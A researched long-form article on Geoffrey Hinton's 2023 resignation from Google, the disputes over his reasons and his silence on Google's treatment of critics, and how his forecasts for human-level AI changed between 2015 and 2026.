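# Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 departure from Google and his shortened forecast for human-level AI

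## Who Geoffrey Hinton is, and the state of AI in spring 2023

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who has worked for about five decades on artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. The press has long called him the "godfather of AI". In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI. The same week he said he now expected AI to overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, though he had once thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. His change of mind drew attention largely because he had helped develop the training method that chatbots rely on, a former student of his was chief scientist at OpenAI (the company behind the best-known chatbot), and he had thought such programs inferior to the brain for most of his career.

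### Neural networks and backpropagation

Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970, worked briefly as a carpenter, and began a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1972. He wanted to work on neural networks when most AI researchers were writing programs from explicit rules and logical symbols. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had built a simple neural network called the Perceptron in the late 1950s, but a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert left the field with the impression that such devices were nonsense. The book did not go that far, Hinton says in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, "but that's how the community interpreted the book". According to TIME's profile *Geoffrey Hinton*, his thesis adviser urged him every week to change his approach, and each time Hinton asked for another six months.

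A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths, called weights, of many connections between simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The weights usually start out random, and training changes them until the network's outputs become useful. Everything the network learns is stored in its weights, so copying them copies what it has learned.

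Rosenblatt's machine had a single layer of adjustable weights, which limited what it could learn. More layers would help, but they made it hard to work out which of the network's many weights to change after a wrong answer, in which direction, and by how much.

Backpropagation, the standard training method, works this out. The network first produces an output, and the training program measures the error, for instance as half the squared difference between that output and the desired one. The program then goes back through the network from the output layer towards the input, using calculus to find how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

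new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

A network with a single weight of 0.5 multiplies its input by 0.5, so an input of 2 gives an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the error is ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2, and it changes at a rate of (1 − 3) × 2 = −4 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error falls to 0.72. Real training adjusts every weight this way at once, example after example, and modern systems have billions of weights.

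Hinton worked on backpropagation with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams while he was a postdoctoral researcher in San Diego. Seppo Linnainmaa had set out the general mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it on neural networks in 1974. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history written for the Computer History Museum, therefore describes the three as "rediscovering" the method. Hinton credits Rumelhart with the basic idea in their collaboration. Their contribution was to show that a network trained this way could learn useful features without being given them. The abstract of *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) reports that training led the "hidden" units, those between input and output, whose values nobody specifies, to represent important features of the task. The Perceptron's simpler training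 procedure could not achieve this.

### AlexNet, Google and the Turing Award

Hinton joined the University of Toronto in 1987 and made it a centre of neural network research, but for the next two decades the networks could not consistently beat other machine learning methods because they lacked data and computing power. Hsu writes that both came from outside the field. The web supplied millions of photographs, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had gig workers sort and label them to make ImageNet, a dataset completed in 2009. Graphics chips, designed for video games, suited the repetitive multiplication that training requires.

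One of Hinton's graduate students, Ilya Sutskever, believed that a neural network's performance would keep rising with the amount of data. In 2011 he talked a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, into building a network for ImageNet, with Hinton supervising. Krizhevsky trained it on a computer with two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house and spent a year tweaking it. The network, later named AlexNet, had about 60 million adjustable parameters and won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper the three wrote, reports its results on an earlier edition of the competition. After training on 1.3 million examples, the network had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first guess was wrong 39.7% of the time, and its top five guesses all were wrong 18.9% of the time, considerably better than any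 earlier system.

Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, but within a few years almost all of them did. Hinton is modest about his own part. He told the museum that "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize", referring to the 2024 physics prize.

Technology companies made offers at once. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, DNNresearch, whose main asset was their expertise, and auctioned the company. According to TIME, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and the London AI laboratory DeepMind all bid, and after a week Hinton chose Google over Baidu, the only other bidder left. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) announced the sale that March but gave no price. Later accounts put it at $44 million.

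The deal let Hinton divide his time between the university and Google, and he did so for ten years, rising to vice president and engineering fellow. Google could offer Hinton, who was in his sixties, the chance to work at a larger scale as well as money. Peter Norvig, then a research director there, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Hinton therefore spent a decade at one of the few companies able to pay for the large-model approach that he later warned about.

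Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most important prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Facebook, for their work on deep (many-layered) neural networks. LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory. All three had kept working on neural networks when colleagues thought them a dead end. Summarizing what they had learned since 2012, LeCun said in Communications of the ACM, "You make those networks bigger and bigger and they work better and better."

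### What Hinton took the models to be for

None of this meant that Hinton thought the machines were catching up with people. His first interest was the brain, and computer models were a way to study it. "I want to understand how the brain computes", he told his university's news service (Robinson, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*). As late as April 2022, in an interview with the venture capital firm GV (2022), he responded to the complaint that artificial networks are biologically unrealistic. He thought that simple, abstract models are useful for studying something as poorly understood as the brain, even when their makers know them to be wrong.

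Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown's report on a talk Hinton gave in May 2023. TIME adds that he therefore thought the way to improve the models was to make them more like brains. He later told an audience, Analytics India Magazine reports, that he had "stopped believing that if you make them more like brains, they'll get better".

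The assumption shaped his research. In late 2022, at NeurIPS, the main annual conference for neural network researchers, he presented a procedure called Forward-Forward. It replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data. Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with what biologists know about neurons, and a method without it might be closer to what the brain does. During the conference, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with ordinary backpropagation on a very large scale.

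Hinton had already expected machines to match people eventually. According to the headline of Robinson's interview, he thought AI would one day surpass the human brain, though getting jokes might take a while. In an October 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything", but that there would first have to be "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". He gave the example of the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, which made networks much better at representing the meanings of words. He thought the field would need a bunch more breakthroughs like it. On this view, human-level AI depended on several inventions that nobody had yet made, so no one could predict when it would arrive.

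### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Forecasts about AI refer to at least two different milestones. The first is human-level AI, which matches people across most mental tasks. It is commonly called AGI, for artificial general intelligence, and Hinton uses "general-purpose AI" to mean roughly the same thing. The second is superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which would presumably come later. Researchers disagree about how much later. Some expect a human-level system to improve itself, or its successors, within months, while others expect progress to take much longer. A forecast for human-level AI therefore implies a date for superintelligence only if the forecaster also has a view about the gap between them.

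Speakers often move between talking about AI that matches or passes human intelligence and AI that far exceeds it, and Hinton did too. In a May 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said of machines more intelligent than people, "I think they're very close to it now", then added that they would be "much more intelligent than us in the future". His phrase to the New York Times, "smarter than people", which SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) reproduces, could mean either. These descriptions also leave open which mental tasks count. Computers had been able to beat every human at chess for years by then, but nobody called them generally intelligent for that.

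In 2019, the three Turing laureates, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, did not seem to expect human-level AI soon. Bengio told Communications of the ACM, "It might take a very long time before we reach human-level AI", because scientists would first need new concepts of how learning works. LeCun thought the best systems of the day had less common sense than a house cat.

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

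The large language model arrived over the following three years. It is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. During training, the model assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next in a passage, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment more probable. Unlike ImageNet's photographs, the text doesn't need people to label it, because it already contains the next word, so training can draw on a large part of what people have put online. To write an answer, the trained model predicts a fragment, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Companies train the model further on examples and ratings from people so that it answers questions helpfully instead of merely continuing the user's text.

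Sceptics took the simple training goal of predicting text as a sign that little could be going on inside the models. The counterargument is that predicting well can be demanding, because it helps to work out the answer before guessing the last line of a detective story or the result of a sum. Hinton and his critics still disagree about how much of this the models of 2023 did.

OpenAI, which Sutskever had co-founded after leaving Google, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Large language models were already several years old, but few people outside the field had used one, and ChatGPT was free and needed no expertise. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Google, whose core business was search, had kept its chatbots largely to itself, although its researchers had devised the transformer. In March, within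 four months of ChatGPT's release, it opened a competing chatbot called Bard to the public.

OpenAI followed with GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, on 14 March. The company reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, while the model behind the original ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. An exam score is weaker evidence of ability for a model than for a person, since the model may have seen very similar questions in training. Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 called their study *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The title was bolder than most of the field would have chosen, but it linked the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a product that anyone could pay to use.

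About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and society losing control of the technology, and asked for independent audits and more regulation. Bengio signed, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist John Hopfield and Elon Musk. Smithsonian magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* counts about 1,400 technology leaders among the early signatories, and Brown writes that the total had passed 27,000 by early May. Leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, signed a separate, milder letter that called for collaboration on AI's promise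 and risks.

The pause letter drew criticism from people with differing views on AI, and no laboratory paused. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, thought it was sensational and distracted from damage that AI systems were already doing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, wanted the pause to be indefinite.

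Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign, but he had begun to sound more pessimistic about AI. When CBS News asked him that March how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian magazine. In the talk that Brown covered, he said that it might be rational to halt development, but that it was naive to think anyone would while Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China.

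## Why he left Google, and what "speaking freely" meant

Hinton told Google in April 2023 that he was resigning. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz published the news on Monday, 1 May, after interviewing him at length the week before at his house in Toronto. Hinton had spoken by phone on Thursday, 27 April, with Sundar Pichai, who ran both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, but he would not tell Metz what they had discussed.

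Accounts differ slightly on when Hinton gave notice and when he left. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* says he gave notice in March, but it relies on the Times article, which says he did so "last month", meaning April. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, says he left in May. CNN reported on 1 May that he had left the week before, and Hinton later gave the date as the end of April.

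According to Metz, Hinton quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Metz also placed him in a "growing chorus of critics" who thought the technology companies were racing toward danger, and wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Hinton objected the same day. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly".

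Metz's and Hinton's accounts are closer than the tweet suggests. Both say Hinton left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI. Metz never wrote that he left to attack Google, but waiting to speak until after he had quit could suggest that he had criticism of the company to share, and Hinton wanted to prevent that inference.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, responded for the company. The Times printed two sentences of his statement, which said that Google remained committed to a responsible approach and was learning to understand emerging risks "while also innovating boldly". The fuller version that Google gave Prakash also credited Hinton with "foundational breakthroughs" and thanked him for a decade of contributions. Dean did not dispute anything Hinton had said or address his warning.

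Over the next nine days Hinton explained his departure to several more interviewers, and the press summarized what he said in different ways. Popular Science said he left to criticize the industry more freely. Fortune carried a report that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns". CNN's headline said he decided to "blow the whistle". Together these reports conflated a retirement, a protest against an employer, a disclosure of secrets and an end to self-censorship. Hinton's own words support the retirement and the end to self-censorship but not the protest or the disclosure, although his remarks about Google are less friendly than his tweet.

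### Age

Hinton told the British magazine The Spectator that week that his reasons were "complicated" (*‘We may be history’*, 2023). The first one he listed was that he was 75 and found technical work harder and harder, because it means remembering many fine details. He also discussed his reasons on 3 May at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review, according to Brown, who covered the talk. Hinton said there that he now forgot to do things when he programmed and that it was time to retire, and he gave his changed view of the brain and digital intelligence as a further reason.

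In a June 2024 interview about the history of AI, a year after he left Google, Hinton gave age as his only reason for leaving. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left "because I was old" and then used the opportunity to warn people. This was a passing remark in a summary of his career, and people simplify their motives in retrospect. But he had also put age first in the week he left, so he didn't invent the reason afterwards.

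Most of the news coverage mentioned his age, but not as a reason he left. That omission has persisted, and in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, recorded after his Nobel Prize, the host introduced him as having left partly to speak more freely about safety and did not mention retirement.

Hinton's reasons for leaving matter because people treat a resignation as a measure of conviction. When a 40-year-old researcher gives up a career to warn the public, observers can reasonably infer that the alarm is sincere and strong. Hinton, however, gave up a half-time job that he was finding hard to do. He may have been just as alarmed, but his departure is weaker evidence of that than the headlines made it seem, so the evidence has to come mainly from what he said about AI.

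### His view of Google

Whenever the idea came up, Hinton denied that he had left Google in protest. On 9 May, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he complained that everybody wanted to spin the story as though he had left because Google was doing bad things, which was "more or less the opposite of the truth". He had hoped that leaving would help the company, since praise from a former employee is easier to believe. He gave The Spectator the same argument as his second reason for leaving.

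He had been less flattering about Google when he spoke to the Times. He said the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, careful not to release anything that might cause harm. But since Microsoft's move with Bing, he said, Google had been racing to deploy the same kind of technology, in a competition that might be impossible to stop.

Hinton blamed competition. He told The Spectator that only a company in the lead can hold its chatbots back, and that after OpenAI gave its technology to Microsoft, "There was no choice." He went further in an interview in Fortune (2023). Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect within a capitalist system, he said, but the law obliged it to serve its shareholders, which was "a very different thing" from serving everyone. He called himself a socialist and said he opposed private ownership of "the means of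 computation".

This position is consistent, but it sets a low standard for "responsibly". Google gets credit for restraint when it had little to lose, and no blame for abandoning that restraint once a competitor threatened its business. Hinton also told the Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He didn't name Google, but it was one of the few companies doing the scaling, so he was criticizing his former employer, even if he didn't call it that.

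Not everyone at Google shared his good opinion of the company. Popular Science cited his tweet alongside an April 2023 Bloomberg report. Many of the Google employees interviewed for that report believed there had been "ethical lapses" in the company's AI development.

### Secrets

Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper on 2 May that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" and say that people should worry seriously about AI getting control over them, according to Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. A whistleblower normally reveals something an employer is hiding, such as a failed test.

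Hinton revealed no inside information in these interviews, and he would not describe his call with Pichai. The one Google system he kept bringing up was PaLM, a large language model that could explain why a joke was funny, and Google had published examples of this in April 2022. Much of what he said about the newest chatbots concerned OpenAI's GPT-4, which was available to paying customers. It was also publicly known that Google had unreleased chatbots. In July 2022 the company had fired an engineer who claimed that one of them was sentient, and had accused him of breaking its data security policies, as CNN recalled in its report on Hinton. Unlike Hinton's interviews, that case did involve inside information.

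PBS interviewer Hari Sreenivasan asked Hinton what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier. "Not much, really," Hinton replied. His warning was a judgement about where the technology was going, based on systems that outsiders could also examine.

### What leaving changed

Hinton told The Spectator that there is "inevitable self-censorship" in working for an organization, even if it doesn't tell its employees what to say, and that he was aware of his own. He did not claim that Google had stopped him from speaking. On PBS he said that employees who talk to the press ought to think about how their remarks will affect the company, because it is paying them. He didn't think it was honest to take the money and ignore the company's interests, and if he stopped taking the money he could say what he thought.

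Hinton had already said much of what made news in May while he was still a Google employee. In March he gave CBS a shortened forecast for general-purpose AI and declined to rule out human extinction. In the same interview, Prakash notes, he said that computers might soon be able to come up with ideas for improving themselves and that people would have to think hard about controlling that. He also said that nobody should want "some big for-profit companies to decide what is true", an odd remark given his concern about embarrassing Google. He balanced it by predicting that Google would be more careful than Microsoft.

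He had also talked about dangers well before he changed his mind. In a 2021 speech quoted by CNN, he warned graduates of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay about autonomous weapons. He found them "much more immediate and much more terrifying" than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". He seems to have kept quiet about a takeover in those years because he did not expect one soon, and his job at Google may have had nothing to do with it.

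His language did get stronger after he left. The cautious double negative he had used on CBS became "a significant chance" in The Spectator. He called for a halt to scaling until the companies understood whether they could control the results, and he talked about Google's duty to its shareholders. He told PBS that about 99% of the money was going into developing AI and 1% into the dangers, and that the split should be closer to half and half. The remarks about scaling, shareholders and spending bear on Google's business, so a scrupulous vice president might have kept them to himself.

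Leaving Google doesn't explain all of the difference between what he said in March and in May, because his opinions were changing at the same time. He told PBS that he had become convinced of the advantages of digital intelligence only "a couple months ago", around the time of the CBS interview, so part of the difference may be that he had grown more worried.

Self-censorship at Google had probably not been hiding a different opinion from Hinton about the pause, at least. Once he was free to endorse it, he argued against it, calling it "completely unrealistic" on PBS, though perhaps a sensible way of getting media attention. Metz had reported in a single sentence that Hinton signed neither of that spring's open letters and that he had not wanted to criticize companies before quitting, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that his job had kept him from signing.

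Giving up the salary did not end his financial interest in AI. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), he had invested in Cohere, a company that builds language models. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer, dismissed talk of AI causing extinction in the same report as "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. By the standard Hinton applied to his Google salary, he ought to bear his stake in Cohere in mind too when he speaks. The stake doesn't seem to have softened his message. Gomez plainly didn't welcome Hinton's warnings, though one could argue that warnings about enormously powerful AI advertise the companies that make it.

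### Gebru and the other critics inside Google

Other people had lost their jobs at Google after criticizing its AI work while still employed there. The best known is Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team. In 2020 she and six colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the prejudices the models pick up from their training text. According to her account in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), the paper had passed Google's usual approval process when the company told its employees on the paper to remove their names. Gebru offered to remove hers if Google told her who had criticized the paper and made its reviews of future research more transparent, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She then emailed a group of women at Google Brain, the company's main AI research group, accusing Google of "silencing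 marginalized voices". The next day she learned she no longer had a job.

Google maintained that she had resigned. Jeff Dean, who later wrote the warm farewell to Hinton, said at the time that her paper raised valid concerns but ignored too much relevant research. In 2021 he apologized for how the company had handled her exit. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that within two weeks, 4,300 people outside Google and more than 2,600 employees had signed a petition against her dismissal. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, said in February 2021 that Google had fired her too (Fortune, 2021).

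Tapper asked Hinton on CNN whether he wished he had stood behind such whistleblowers more. Hinton replied that their concerns were rather different from his, that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

People who had spoken up as employees disliked the answer. The Daily Dot reported that many people in technology pointed to employees, especially women, who had raised the alarm while they still had jobs to lose. Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during a decade in a position of power, especially after Google forced Gebru out. She considered it a privilege to be able to skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

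Meredith Whittaker was harsher. She had organized employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google built image-recognition software for military drones, and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, while Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who hadn't shown up when others were taking real risks. She said she had not seen him at the rallies, or supporting anyone once Google began to push back. She argued that employees who stay silent while a company punishes people for raising concerns are tacitly endorsing the punishment. She took his remark about what was "existentially serious" to mean that the harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential to *him*.

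Whittaker could speak only to what she saw, and Hinton may have objected to Maven privately. But her complaint is in one respect harder to answer than Mitchell's. Hinton can say that he and Gebru worried about different things, but that defense doesn't work for Maven, because he had opposed military AI for decades. According to Metz, he left an American university in the 1980s partly because he did not want Pentagon money.

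He answered some of this in Rolling Stone that August. He said he had not dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. He still considered the possibility that digital intelligence would replace people a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, although he said these were "happening now" and needed urgent attention. In the Edinburgh interview he gave a better reason for concentrating on a takeover. He said people already recognized the other threats, whereas many dismissed this one as science fiction because they thought the models understood nothing and were "just stochastic parrots," a phrase from the title of Gebru's paper.

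Hinton's critics made two complaints. The first was about which danger deserves more attention now. His ranking of the dangers addresses that, but the disagreement is about probability as much as size. A takeover would be far worse than a biased hiring program, but the program already exists, and Whittaker saw no evidence that a takeover was coming. The second complaint was about Hinton's silence over Gebru in December 2020. He still thought then that machines smarter than people were decades away, so preoccupation with a more serious threat can't explain his silence. The only explanation he has given that fits the date is that his colleagues gave conflicting accounts. That is a reasonable ground for not taking her side, but he could have defended the right of Google's researchers to publish on the risks of its products without settling who was at fault.

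Whittaker also responded to Hinton's remark that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving. She agreed that it is easier personally but doubted that it is more effective, because employees who act together can withhold the work a company depends on. There is some support for her view in the case of Maven. After thousands of employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Gebru's case is evidence against it, since she lost her job over the paper and Google released Bard a little over two years later. Hinton had more standing in the company than either woman, but he did not publicly try to change its course while he was there, so nobody knows what a protest from him would have achieved.

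## What he forecast, and how the forecast has moved

Hinton gave his best-known forecast in a tweet. On 2 May 2023, the day after the Times published its article, a Twitter user reminded him that he had once expected AI to become smarter than a human in 30 to 50 years, and asked for his current estimate. "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence," Hinton replied the next day. He added that he could be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people, and that nobody really knew, "which is why we should worry now".

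He had given a different forecast on television about five weeks earlier, and he has given several more since. Most were answers to questions, and none came with a definition precise enough to tell later whether AI had reached the milestone. In the table, his own words are in quotation marks, and the other entries are figures from press reports. The last column counts the years from the date he spoke.

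| Date | Where | What would arrive | Forecast | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | The New Yorker | Advanced AI, undefined | "No sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later |
| March 2023 | CBS (his earlier view) | General-purpose AI | "like 20 to 50 years" | 2043 to 2073 |
| March 2023 | CBS (his new view) | General-purpose AI | "20 years or less" | By 2043 |
| 1 May 2023 | New York Times (his earlier view) | AI smarter than people | "30 to 50 years or even longer away" | 2053 to 2073, or later |
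| 3 May 2023 | Twitter | AI smarter than people | "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| Early 2024 | Romanes Lecture, Oxford | AI smarter than people | "in the next 20 years, I'd say with a probability of 0.5" | 50% by 2044 |
| Early 2024 | Romanes Lecture, Oxford | AI much smarter than people | "probably in the next hundred years" | By 2124 |
| April 2025 | CBS | AGI | 10 years or less | By 2035 |
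| August 2025 | CNN | AGI | "sometime between five and 20 years" | 2030 to 2045 |
| September 2026 | Press reports | Unclear | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| November 2026 | PBS, *Firing Line* | AI smarter than people | 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |
| November 2026 | Hinton Lectures, Toronto | AI smarter than people | "It might happen within 10 years" | By 2036 |

### Two versions of the old forecast

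Hinton's earlier forecast is less certain than most accounts suggest when they describe the revision as a move from 30 to 50 years down to 5 to 20. On CBS in March 2023, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years. Five weeks later he told the Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer.

Journalists repeated the Times version but usually dropped the words "or even longer." The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023), a collection of predictions by technology leaders published two days after the tweet, gave his original forecast as 30 to 50 years. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* gave the same figure in 2025. Without the dropped words, Hinton appears to have been fairly sure that AI would overtake people by about 2073.

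The two versions could be consistent. General-purpose AI is a less demanding standard than AI that is smarter than people, so Hinton could have expected the first in 20 to 50 years and the second somewhat later. He may also have been recalling a loosely held opinion and rounding it differently each time.

Hinton's 2015 remark supports the longer version. In a New Yorker profile that November of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, Hinton said he did not expect AI to succeed before 2070. That was at least 55 years away, which is beyond both ranges and fits only the "even longer" in the Times. But he said it in conversation, and he had more than seven years to shorten his forecast before he looked back on it in 2023. He may well have held the "20 to 50 years" estimate at some point in between.

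### From "20 years or less" to one chance in two

The "5" in the tweet had come up earlier, on CBS. After Hinton said "20 years or less", the interviewer mentioned that some people thought it could be five years and asked whether that was silly. Hinton said that a few years earlier he would have said "no way", but that he "wouldn't completely rule that possibility out now". By May, five years was the low end of his own range. He seems to have meant it as the earliest date he could take seriously, and nothing he said that spring suggests that he thought 2028 likely.

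His range was not extreme for its time. The day before the tweet, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said at a Wall Street Journal event that human-level AI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", The Next Web reported. The upper end of Hinton's range was 20 years, twice as long.

In early 2024 Hinton gave the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at Oxford. He said that AI would get smarter than people within the next 20 years "with a probability of 0.5", and would probably be much smarter within a hundred. In his tweet nine or ten months earlier, 20 years was the far end of the range, the date by which he expected this to have happened, whereas the lecture gave it only even odds by then. If both statements meant what they appear to mean, his forecast got longer between them. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* nevertheless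 treats the lecture's forecast as a further shortening.

More likely, the tweet never meant as much as it appeared to. Hinton had said he was not confident and might be totally wrong, and a 50% chance within 20 years is a reasonable way to put a number on that. The lecture figure is the best guide to what he believed in his first year after Google, because it is the only entry in the table where he says how sure he is.

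### The same words in a later year

Hinton's May 2023 forecast of "5 to 20 years" covered 2028 to 2043. In August 2025, he told CNN that a reasonable bet for AGI was between five and 20 years, which by then meant 2030 to 2045. To keep his original dates, he would have had to say "about 3 to 18 years". By repeating the phrase, he moved both ends of the window two years later without appearing to change his mind.

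Four months earlier, in April 2025, Hinton told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he expected and that AGI could arrive in 10 years or less, Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. That would be by 2035, a decade before the end of the range he gave in August. Part of the gap comes from his wording, since he said only that AGI *could* arrive within ten years, and the August range includes that possibility. But the difference also suggests how much his answers vary between interviews when little has happened in between, so a change of a few years in either direction in a single interview means very little.

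Some of the variation in Hinton's reported forecast that August came from the press coverage. He was speaking at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, and Fox Business, relying on Forbes, reported that he believed AGI could be as little as a few years away. Fox Business did not mention that his range went up to 20 years.

The figures for 2026 need more care because they mostly reached the public through reports of broadcasts. The least secure is the 5 to 10 years that the press attributed to him in September. His prominent interview that month was with Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC, and NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that they discussed the possibility of human extinction within a decade. Someone could easily mistake that for a forecast of when AI will overtake people.

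Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi newspaper that carried an agency report, attributes the range of 3 to 10 years to Hinton's interview with Margaret Hoover on the PBS programme *Firing Line*, in which they discussed his forthcoming book, *Smarter Than Us*. The figure is a paraphrase, but a Chinese translation of the interview, in 凤凰网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), supports the claim that his forecast has shortened and gives a reason. Hinton told Hoover that he used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, but had since talked to people inside the large technology companies who were very worried that it might arrive in the next few years.

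Hinton based the early end of his new range partly on what insiders told him. Their views deserve weight because they see unreleased models, but outsiders can't check their impressions, and those who confide in him are probably more worried than their colleagues.

Hinton's forecast has changed less since 2023 in calendar dates than in years from the date of speaking. The range has roughly halved, from 5–20 years to 3–10 years, but the near end has moved slightly later, from 2028 to 2029, and the far end has come forward from 2043 to 2036. The middle, measured by ratios, has hardly moved. The middle of 5 to 20 is 10 years, because 10 is twice 5 and half of 20, and that gave 2033 when he tweeted. The middle of 3 to 10 is about five and a half years, which gives 2032. In August 2025 the same method would have given 2035.

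If we take his ranges at face value, Hinton has dropped the later part of his window since 2023 and no longer talks as though human-level AI might take until the 2040s. He made two statements consistent with this change in the same month, including one in Toronto where he said "within 10 years." The change is real but much smaller than the one he announced in 2023, and headlines about an ever-shrinking timeline mostly reflect the three and a half years that have passed.

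### Smarter, or much smarter

These comparisons are imperfect because Hinton was not forecasting the same thing each time. He said "general purpose AI" on CBS and "smarter than people" in the Times. The reports from 2025 use the term AGI, and by the *Firing Line* interview he was talking about superintelligence.

In October 2026, Hinton told the Guardian that superintelligence "means smarter than people" and that the word's meaning had been very clear for at least 20 years, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He was objecting to President Trump's wish to rename AI "superintelligence", so he had a reason to keep the definition short. If we take him at his word, "smarter than us" and "superintelligence" are the same milestone, and the later rows of the table are at least roughly comparable with the tweet.

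Superintelligence usually means AI *much* smarter than people, which Hinton has treated as a later event than AI that is merely smarter. In the Romanes Lecture he said it could take up to a hundred years. The reports from November 2026 do not distinguish between the two. Amar Ujala's summary describes AI becoming more intelligent than people in 3 to 10 years, but the article below it describes AI becoming far more intelligent. In Toronto that month, Hinton said he had long believed that networks "much more intelligent than us" were a very long way off. He had since changed his mind and now thought they were "very close", according to *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (Linda Ikeji's Blog, 2026).

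How far his forecast moved between 2024 and 2026 therefore depends on whether he meant AI that is smarter than people or AI that is much smarter. For smarter AI, he went from even odds by 2044 to a range of 2029 to 2036, a substantial but not startling change. For much smarter AI, he went from "probably in the next hundred years" to "very close". That would be the largest change in the series, larger than the one in 2023, and he has not drawn attention to it. I would not put much weight on this reading, since he tends to switch between the two phrases when he talks, but "superintelligence" in a headline could mean either.

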